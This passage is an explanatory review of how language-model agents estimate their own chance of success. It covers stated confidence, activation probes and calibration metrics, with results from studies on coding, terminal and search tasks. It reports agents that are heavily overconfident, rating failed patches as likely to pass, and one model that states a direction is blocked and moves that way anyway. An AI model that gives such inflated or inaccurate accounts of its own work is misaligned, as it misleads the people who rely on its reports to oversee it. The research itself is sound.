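# Stated and probed success estimates in language-model agents, and whether they predict what the agents do

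## What a success estimate is and how it can be tested

A success estimate is an estimate of the probability that a given agent will succeed at a given task. A language-model agent is a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that works on a task in several steps, usually by calling tools such as a command line or a web browser, and sees the result of each action before taking the next. Often nobody can tell until late whether an attempt will succeed. For example, a software patch may look complete and still fail its tests. People who run agents want success estimates to help them decide whether to start a job, let it continue or hand it to a human. An agent could also use the estimates itself, by declining tasks at which it would probably fail. Whether agents do this is a separate question from whether the estimates are accurate.

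The question goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked language models for the probability that an answer they had just given was correct. They also trained the models to predict, before giving any answer, the probability of getting a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". Large models separated their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well. P(IK) worked well on trivia questions like those in its training, but on other kinds of question it was often far from the actual frequency of correct answers.

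In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended success estimates from single outputs, such as trivia answers, to whole tasks. They define P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", as the probability that an agent running on a particular model completes a particular task, given the information available when someone asks for the estimate. That information may be the task description alone, half of the agent's work or a finished patch. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent write a number from 0 to 100 next to every action to estimate the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. Hathidara prefers this to estimating the chance that the current step is right, because a long task has many valid routes and "the correct next step" is often ill-defined, whereas the final outcome is clear.

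### The value function

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, already has a quantity of this kind. It starts from a policy, which maps the agent's current situation to the probabilities of its next actions. A language model fits that description. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, take the text so far as the situation, the next piece of text as the action, and the lengthened text as the new situation. For an agent, the text also contains whatever the tools have returned. A reward r arrives at the end, and the value function is the reward to expect from situation s if the same policy carries on:

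V(s) = E[r | s]

Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

V(s) = 1 × P(success | s) + 0 × P(failure | s) = P(success | s)

so the value of a situation is simply the probability of success from there. An agent rarely sees the whole situation (it may not have opened the file that contains the bug), and Hathidara therefore conditions on the history of actions and feedback that the agent has seen.

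The value V depends on the policy as well as the task. One model may fix a bug nine times in ten while another fails to fix it, and a single model's chances change once it has edited the wrong file. One attempt yields only a 1 or a 0, so researchers measure V by restarting the model from the same situation many times and taking the fraction of successes. Xu and colleagues do this at paragraph breaks in a model's reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues drew thirty answers to each question, so twenty right answers meant a true P(IK) of two thirds. Repeating attempts this way takes a lot of computation with agents. Kaddour and colleagues, whose coding attempts ran for up to about fifteen minutes each, instead compare their estimates with the outcome of a single attempt at each of 100 tasks.

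### Three sources of an estimate

The simplest way to get a success estimate is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. The literature calls the answer, such as "70%", verbalized confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asks for a percentage, while *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) offers ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The estimate can also come from an agent that isn't doing the task. Kaddour and colleagues ask a second agent, which runs on the same model and has read-only access to the code. Its estimate cannot affect the first agent unless someone passes it on.

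A probe estimates success from a model's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes text, rather than from what the model writes. To build one, a researcher records the activations from many attempts, notes which attempts succeeded, and trains a small separate predictor on this data. The predictor can then turn new activations into a score. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) applies this approach to agents working in Bash, SQL and Python. One of its methods reads activations where the agent decides on an action, and another summarizes how they change over the attempt. Training a probe does not change the model, and the probe can predict success from information the model itself does not use.

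A value head is an extra output layer on the network, trained to predict V(s) from the activations. Its arithmetic can be much the same as a probe's, but developers may train the rest of the network along with the head, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK), and they can use its output during training or to choose between actions.

Studies of question answering often use another signal as well, the probability that the model assigned to its answer. This probability is easy to interpret when the model chooses among four options, but it is much less clear what it would refer to in a repair job of forty tool calls.

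### Accuracy, prediction and influence

Researchers can test whether an estimate from any of these sources is accurate, whether it predicts what the agent chooses, and whether changing it would change the choice. The same estimate can pass some of these tests and fail others.

A success estimate can be compared with outcomes, to test its accuracy, or with the agent's later behaviour, to test whether it predicts the agent's choice. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested one set of confidence ratings both ways. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, with no hint that a decision would follow. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to commit it to a (fictitious) user or withhold it. The ratings that the models wrote out mostly separated committed answers from withheld ones better than they separated right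 answers from wrong ones.

Even a perfect prediction of the choice would not settle the third question, whether the estimate causes the choice. A task's difficulty may separately lower the estimate and lead the agent to decline, so that the estimate predicts the refusal without causing it. Kumaran claims only that the written rating and the later decision reflect a shared internal state.

To test whether an estimate affects what an agent does, an experimenter has to change the estimate and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The experimenter can edit a stated estimate before the agent makes its choice, and there are several ways to intervene on activations. Kumaran and colleagues use activation steering. They take the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence trials, add it to or subtract it from the activations on new questions, and count how often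 the model then declines to answer. Another method is to erase the information the probe was reading from the activations and check whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which gave this test its name, distinguishes between information that a researcher can extract from a model and information that influences its behaviour. A third method, patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into another to see whether the output changes to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as testing whether the information is sufficient for the behaviour. Harding's "Use Criterion", a similar condition from philosophy discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), counts a pattern of activations as representing something only if the system uses that information to perform the task.

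An estimate is decision-driving if its value helps cause the agent's choice, and a passive readout if it plays no part in it. Intervention experiments can mislead, because an intervention that damages the agent's general ability will change its behaviour regardless of what happens to the estimate. Xu and colleagues zeroed out the activations that best predicted value, and accuracy in mathematics collapsed. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the activations they removed may overlap with those that are merely large.

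The word "post-hoc" causes trouble at this point. It can mean that the estimate came after the attempt, or that the estimate played no part in the choice, like a justification thought up later. Neither implies the other. In one experiment Barkan and colleagues had models predict their success on coding problems in advance, and then had them attempt every problem regardless, so the predictions came early and decided nothing. An agent that rates its finished patch, and withholds the patch when the rating is low, is in the opposite position: the estimate comes after the attempt and drives the next choice. "After-the-fact" is a better word for the timing and "passive readout" for the lack of influence. (Statisticians also use "post-hoc" for rescaling a set of estimates after collecting them, which is what Kaddour and colleagues mean by "post-hoc Platt scaling".)

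### Measuring accuracy on ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and solves four. Estimator A gives every task a 0.4 probability of success. Estimator B gives 0.9 to each of the four tasks the agent solves and 0.7 to each of the six it fails.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.38 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.46 |
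| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.298 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the true success rate, which for B is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38. Real agents can be more overconfident than this. Kaddour and colleagues report one that predicted 77% success and succeeded on 22% of tasks. Because overconfidence is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Subtracting 0.38 from all of B's estimates, for example, would change them to 0.52 and 0.32 and bring overconfidence to zero, but the estimates would still be far too low on the successes and too high on the failures.

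The expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. It groups the estimates into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's mean estimate and its share of successes, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. B's 0.9 bin has a gap of 0.1 and its 0.7 bin a gap of 0.7, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. After the subtraction, B's ECE is still 0.384. The result also depends heavily on the choice of bins. The table uses ten bins of equal width, as Hathidara does. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins, which with only ten tasks leaves one task per bin. A's ECE then rises from 0 to 0.48, slightly worse than B's. ECE is therefore unreliable on small samples.

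The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so lower is better. For A it is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24, and for B it is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.298. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so by this measure B is worse than a shrug. The score has a useful property. If the true probability is p and the estimate is c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

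The first term does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c equals p. An estimator therefore can't expect to improve the score by reporting a number higher or lower than its actual estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and this property is why Hathidara can use the Brier score as a training reward.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The ten tasks make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one success and one failure. B ranks all of them correctly, so its AUROC is 1. A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so subtracting 0.38 from each of B's estimates leaves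 its AUROC at 1.

A high AUROC calls for some caution when it is computed from estimates at every step of an attempt. Hathidara lists three reasons why a step's estimate may rank correctly: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. Only the second is foresight about the attempt itself. In recordings from three text-based environments, a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output reached AUROCs of 0.787 to 0.855. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step rules out task ease and nearness to the end as explanations. B's perfect score on ten different tasks could come entirely from knowing which tasks are easy.

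### When the agent has to choose

Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one, with the option to decline. If the probability of success is p, accepting a contract earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.5. Suppose an agent accepts these contracts only when its estimate is above 0.5. With A's better-calibrated estimates, it declines everything and earns $0, while with B's it accepts everything and loses $2 (4 − 6 = −2).

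Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the agent with B's estimates accept exactly the four tasks it can solve and earn +4. No threshold does this with A's estimates, which never vary, so the agent takes either all ten tasks or none. B's estimates separate the tasks the agent can solve from those it can't, but they don't match its actual chances of success, so someone has to learn from earlier outcomes that 0.8 is the right threshold.

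All of this assumes that the agent uses its estimates to decide. An agent could instead write B's numbers and then flip a coin for each contract. Its statements would still rank the ten tasks perfectly, but on average it would accept two of the tasks it can solve and three of those it can't, and lose $1. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.1 would change none of its choices. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported estimates in their own data may not match whatever "true confidence" guides the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) illustrates a similar mismatch with three failures in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. These are only three examples, and the reports were about walls rather than the model's chance of success.

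The reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.3 chance of success on each of the four tasks it can solve and 0.6 on each of the six it can't, and accepts any task with an estimate above 0.5. Its estimates determine every choice, yet it accepts all six tasks it can't solve and loses $6. Its overconfidence is only 0.08, about a fifth of B's.

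## How accurate agents' stated estimates are before, during and after a task

Studies of stated estimates differ in which model they ask, when they ask it and what it may look at first. Kaddour and colleagues have a second agent inspect the first one's work, while Barkan and colleagues interrupt the agent that is doing the task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ask before the agent has interacted with the machine it will work on. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, require a numerical estimate with every action.

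| Experiment | Who estimates | When | What the estimator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | A second agent on the same model | Before, at three points during, and after | The code, plus the partial work or the finished patch |
| Barkan and colleagues, single-step tasks | The model that will do the task | Before | The task description |
| Barkan and colleagues, multi-step tasks | The agent doing the task | After every tool call, and after submission | Its own history |
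| Suvarna and colleagues | The model that will do the task | Before | The task description |
| Li and colleagues | The agent doing the task | With every tool call | Its own history |

All of the studies ask for a percentage or a number from 0 to 1, so the answers are easy to put on one scale, but the wording of the request varies. In their single-step experiment, Barkan and colleagues warn the model that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake", while Suvarna and colleagues ask for a probability without any warning, and the models were overconfident in both cases.

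### Estimates from a second agent

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that involve about four files each. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A fresh agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success under four conditions.

Before the attempt, this agent read the task and searched the code, but could not edit files or run anything. During the attempt, it read the work done so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, with a prompt asking whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. After the attempt, it received the finished patch, already applied to the code, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The fourth condition also took place after the attempt, but with instructions to look for bugs before giving a number.

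These are not strictly self-reports, because they come from a second agent that didn't do the work. When that agent reviews a finished patch, it doesn't see how the first agent produced it, so it can lack information the first agent had, such as a test failure along the way.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
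| Mean estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate, after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC, after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

(The mean estimates before the attempt and after the bug search are the true rate plus the reported overconfidence. Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.)

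The agents tended to be overconfident. Across all models and conditions, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between easy and hard tasks.

All three models' estimates before and after the attempt scored worse than a constant guess equal to the model's success rate would have. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of such tasks, so answering 0.35 every time would give a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23 (lower is better). GPT's best score across the three conditions was 0.31. The gap was much wider for Gemini (0.51 against 0.17) and slightly smaller for Claude (0.26 against 0.20).

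For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, even though a reviewer of a finished patch has more information. This is the paper's most surprising result and one of its weakest. The differences in AUROC range from 0.02 to 0.09, with intervals about 0.25 wide, and Kaddour and colleagues say that none is statistically significant. They find the consistency across models suggestive. But if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all favor the earlier estimates one time in eight, and these comparisons aren't independent, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

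The agents' confidence fell during the attempt. GPT's mean estimate went from 67% at the first checkpoint to 47% at the last, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The fall did little to show which attempts would fail, because the average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points).

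The Claude figures also show that an agent's average estimate can be fairly close to its actual success rate even when its estimates barely distinguish successes from failures. Halfway through, Claude's mean estimate was only 10 points too high, much closer than before the attempt, but its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. By the last checkpoint Claude was underconfident, and its AUROC was still 0.52. Gemini's AUROC, however, improved from 0.49 to 0.64.

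### Does a search for bugs add information?

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence for every model. For example, one failed patch was meant to make a library website return a new identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition to the list of fields the site fetches, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find problems followed the data further, noticed that the code that builds the output would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

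But when most attempts fail, lowering every estimate will improve calibration, even if the reviewer is no better at telling which patches pass. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

| Points by which the bug search lowered estimates | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
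| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates about equally on successes and failures. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more on failures, as we would expect if they were finding real bugs, and their AUROCs rose as a result. With so few successes, though, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

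If GPT's improvement is only a shift, simple arithmetic should be able to match it. Platt scaling takes each original estimate s and replaces it with

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are two constants fitted to attempts whose outcomes are already known. As long as a is positive, this leaves the AUROC unchanged. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it brought the calibration error (ECE) down from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt only reached 0.30.

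Estimates with an ECE of 0.01 can still be of little use for choosing between tasks. When the original estimates carry little information about the outcome, the best-fitting a is close to zero, and every task gets a number near the overall success rate. Estimator A in the ten-task example has this problem even though it is perfectly calibrated. Fitting the constants also requires outcomes from earlier attempts. The bug-finding prompt doesn't need them, but it takes roughly twice as many steps and costs $0.52 per review instead of $0.23.

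The overconfidence can't come mainly from models favouring their own work. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both models were overconfident about both sets. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's, but Gemini's estimates were also higher for GPT's patches, by 19 points.

### Estimates from the agent doing the task

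In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The models attempted the problems in separate conversations. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons before answering could solve the problem first and then report how it went.

All the Llama, GPT and Claude models overestimated their success rate, and most ranked the problems better than chance. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident, and the more capable ones also tended to rank problems better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, but several of them still ranked problems better than most of the Claude models did. In the contract experiment, models that had just seen themselves fail about half of their tasks still predicted success more than half the time.

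Their third experiment is closer to how people use agents. Five OpenAI and five Claude configurations worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of completing the task, and after submitting a solution, it estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The agents were told they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on whether they solved the task.

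The agents' estimates mostly did not improve as they worked on a task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Their ability to rank tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail improved over the first few steps, then fell below where it had started, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and more slowly on the tasks they would fail, eventually narrowing the gap. Among the OpenAI models, ranking improved step by step, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest solver in the group, became much less overconfident as it worked. Models that reason before acting were no better than the others at estimating their chances of success.

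For four of the ten configurations, all from OpenAI, the estimate given after submission ranked tasks significantly better than the estimate given after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models' estimates also recovered when the models were asked to reflect on what they had submitted. This would be surprising if seeing their own work had made the estimates worse, because the models had been able to see that work throughout the task.

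Whether confidence rises or falls during a task therefore depends on the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 41 points between the first and last checkpoints when it read another agent's partial work, while the Claude Sonnet models' confidence in their own work rose. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and prompts, and a prompt that asks about signs of confusion may well lead a model to find some.

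Late-step figures also need careful interpretation. When an agent finishes early, Barkan and colleagues carry its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so the results at step 60 combine agents still working with agents that stopped long before. Kaddour and colleagues place their checkpoints at fractions of the attempt's final length, which isn't known while the attempt is running. Pooling estimates from every step is even more misleading. In Hathidara's experiments, an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent had a pooled AUROC of 0.784, but when set to always pick its most likely output, it wrote exactly 0.50 for every task at its first step.

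### Terminal tasks and newer models

In October 2026 Suvarna and colleagues published models' advance estimates of their success on command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and processing data. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, with two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model gave five estimates after seeing only the task description, and the researchers averaged them. They measured the true success rate by running up to 32 attempts per task.

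On TBLite, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the figures were 15, 24 and 41 points respectively. Adding each figure to the model's success rate on that benchmark gives its approximate mean estimate.

| | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: mean estimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
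| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

On TBLite, the estimates of the strongest and weakest models in the table differ by only 6 points, while their success rates differ by 31 points. This suggests that GLM-5.2 looks better calibrated largely because it succeeds more often, so similarly optimistic estimates are closer to its actual success rate. On one task about token authentication, for example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Suvarna and colleagues interpret the results slightly differently, concluding that small models are worse at anticipating their own success.

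The models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, so the estimates depend on the task. They seem to depend much less on which model will attempt it. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by always answering with its success rate. Suvarna and colleagues did not measure how well the estimates rank tasks.

In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), GPT-5.5 estimated whether it could complete terminal tasks. Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.192 on 46 matched tasks. Changes to the software around the model lowered these to 0.149 and 0.143, but with so few tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

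*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, as a judge of completed runs. The runs came from other models, so this test is further from self-report than Kaddour's. Asked directly for the chance that a run had succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol had AUROCs of 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.50 on a benchmark of office workflows and 0.54 on one of long tasks that need specialist skills. Qwen-3.8 27B, a much smaller model, did better on all three (0.66, 0.60 and 0.65). Both models were heavily overconfident on the two benchmarks where the agents failed most often.

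King and colleagues then tested a method that breaks "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims, looks for evidence on each in the record of the run, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the results. Multiplication alone lowers the estimate, since four claims at 0.9 each give 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. As with the bug-finding prompt, calibration improved everywhere, but whether the ranking improved depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROCs rose to 0.62, 0.67 and 0.65, which seems to be a real improvement in telling successes from failures. Qwen's ECE fell from between 0.18 and 0.49 to between 0.09 and 0.13, but its AUROC dropped on SWE-bench Verified and hardly changed elsewhere. Even its best Brier scores, 0.20 to 0.24, are about what a constant estimate at each benchmark's success rate would get, though the method doesn't require knowing that rate.

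Agents also aren't optimistic in all their forecasts about themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked some of the newest agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, how long a task would take them. The agents mostly overestimated the time, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

### Search tools and code tools

The kind of tool an agent uses during a task seems to affect the accuracy of its estimates. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one was told in its prompt that it could call a tool, and one was trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was web-style search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They then averaged the confidence of the wrong answers on questions that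 all three versions got wrong.

| Mean confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Tool by prompting | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code: MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

On every dataset, search raised confidence in wrong answers and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may take the results as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by making searches return nothing or hiding the error messages.

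The subject matter could also explain part of the difference, because every search question was about facts and every code question was about mathematics. The measure covers only wrong answers, so it can't distinguish a general drop in confidence from a better sense of which answers are wrong. The code-using model was still nearly 90% confident in its mistakes. The result is a good reason to measure search agents and coding agents separately, but it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and may not hold for large ones.

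### Why more information can fail to help

New evidence should change an estimate only to the extent that it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of an agent's patches are correct, and that a patch looks plausible in 95% of the correct cases and 85% of the incorrect ones. Seeing a plausible patch should then move the estimate to

(0.35 × 0.95) / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.85) ≈ 0.38

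which is hardly a change. If the patch instead passes a test that 95% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones pass, the same calculation gives 0.72. A long record of an attempt can contain a great deal of the first kind of evidence and almost none of the second.

Kaddour and colleagues propose that seeing a finished patch anchors the reviewer on how plausible it looks and stops it thinking about how hard the task is. In their example, a web browser needed support for a new dark-mode setting. Before the attempt, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it would be hard to get the setting's exact name right without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed.

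Unlike in the example, seeing the patch did not consistently raise reviewers' estimates, so patches don't seem to reassure them in general. GPT's mean estimate rose by 3 points, but Claude's fell by 3 and Gemini's by 22. Anchoring could still worsen the ranking without raising the average. The bug-finding prompt, which should counteract anchoring, did bring the AUROC back up for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT. The case for anchoring therefore rests on a few differences in AUROC, all within the noise.

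Larger studies point the other way. Li and colleagues ran five open-weight models on 646 research questions, eight times each, for nearly 26,000 attempts in total. The agents searched the web and reported their confidence with each tool call. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through an attempt, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the final answer. In this study, having a finished answer made the estimates far better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they remained badly overconfident. Mean confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, while only 31% of attempts succeeded.

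Li and colleagues attribute the weak early estimates to path switching. An agent that is 70% confident in one line of search may abandon it two steps later, and its earlier confidence is then weak evidence about whether its final answer is right. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 87% of attempts contained at least one detectable switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence had almost no correlation with being right before the last switch (below 0.15), but the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This pattern held among questions of similar difficulty. Because the last switch tends to come near the end of an attempt, some of the rise may just reflect that the agent has nearly finished.

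A comparison with terminal work supports their account. Commands change files, which makes it harder to start over, and agents in a terminal switched direction much less often. These agents' halfway estimates were also better, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. However, these figures compare attempts at different tasks, so they could partly reflect the agents' knowledge of which tasks are easy.

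Suvarna and colleagues have evidence that avoids this problem. They ran Qwen3.5-9B 32 times on each TBLite task, had a model score each attempt on its own using the log of commands and outputs, and kept the attempt with the highest score. Picking at random succeeded 42% of the time, picking by Qwen3.5-9B's own scores 54%, and picking by GLM-5.2's scores 65%. The best possible picks would have succeeded 85% of the time. The attempts being compared were all at the same task, so task difficulty can't explain the gain. Both models could partly tell successful attempts from failed ones, which they shouldn't have been able to do if seeing finished work simply overwhelmed their judgement. The prompt did include an instruction to distrust the agent's claims of success, much like the one in the bug-finding prompt.

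Anchoring may still contribute when an agent reviews a patch without running it, but it can't be the general reason later estimates are poor, because in several settings they aren't. The kind of evidence the agent has fits the results better. A search agent has good grounds for confidence if it has found a page matching every clue, and for doubt if it has found nothing. On SWE-bench Pro, a patch looks much the same to a reviewer whether or not it will pass tests the reviewer cannot run. The agent also has to use the evidence in its estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the entire record of each office workflow but ranked the runs no better than chance until King and colleagues made it check the claims one at a time.

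## What can be read from a model's activations about its chance of success

A model's activations can contain information about its chance of success that its stated estimate doesn't reflect. Researchers use probes to look for this information. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built one of the simplest kinds in *No Answer Needed*. They gave six open-weight models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer. They then labelled each recording by whether the model's answer was right.

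The probe comes from two averages. Let μ₁ be the average activation over the questions the model got right, and μ₀ the average over those it got wrong. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction that points from wrong answers towards right ones. A new question with activation h gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), so a question with activation (2.5, 4) scores (0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 2 = 0.5. The score is positive, which puts the question on the side of the right answers. Its second number makes no difference, because right and wrong answers had the same average there.

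The scores on this scale rank questions but are not probabilities, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance. The ranking is enough to compute an AUROC, but measuring calibration requires first converting the scores to probabilities, for example by Platt scaling.

Someone building a probe also has to choose which layer to read. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions for this choice. Probes on early layers ranked questions poorly, and the ranking stopped improving around the middle of each network. Training on 160 questions already gave a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of about 48,500.

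A larger probe can pick up more complicated patterns, but it may also solve the task itself. To check for this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared probes of one, two and four layers on an agent in a grid world.

### Transfer to new kinds of question

A probe has to be tested on questions it wasn't trained on, preferably of a different kind. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs only on trivia, then tested it on birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic medals, simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor trained on the same trivia results but using only the text of the question. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

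| Test questions | Question text only | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On the trivia questions, the predictor that read only the text did slightly better than the probe, so a high AUROC there doesn't show that the activations contain anything beyond what can be predicted from the text. On new subjects, the text predictor got much worse and the probe outperformed it. This suggests the activations contain information more general than the topics and phrasings that correlate with right answers in TriviaQA.

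The probe also beat stated confidence on average. On simple sums, however, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

No method worked well on GSM8K. Training the probe on more trivia data didn't help, so the problem was not a shortage of examples. Probes trained on the other datasets mostly did reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset, but their directions were often nearly at right angles to one another. A model may therefore have several different signals that correlate with success, each tied to a kind of task, rather than one general estimate of its chances.

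The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" scored even lower than the ones they answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also reflects confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, so training would have favoured a direction that separates out those questions.

### Fitting the outcome or the next estimate

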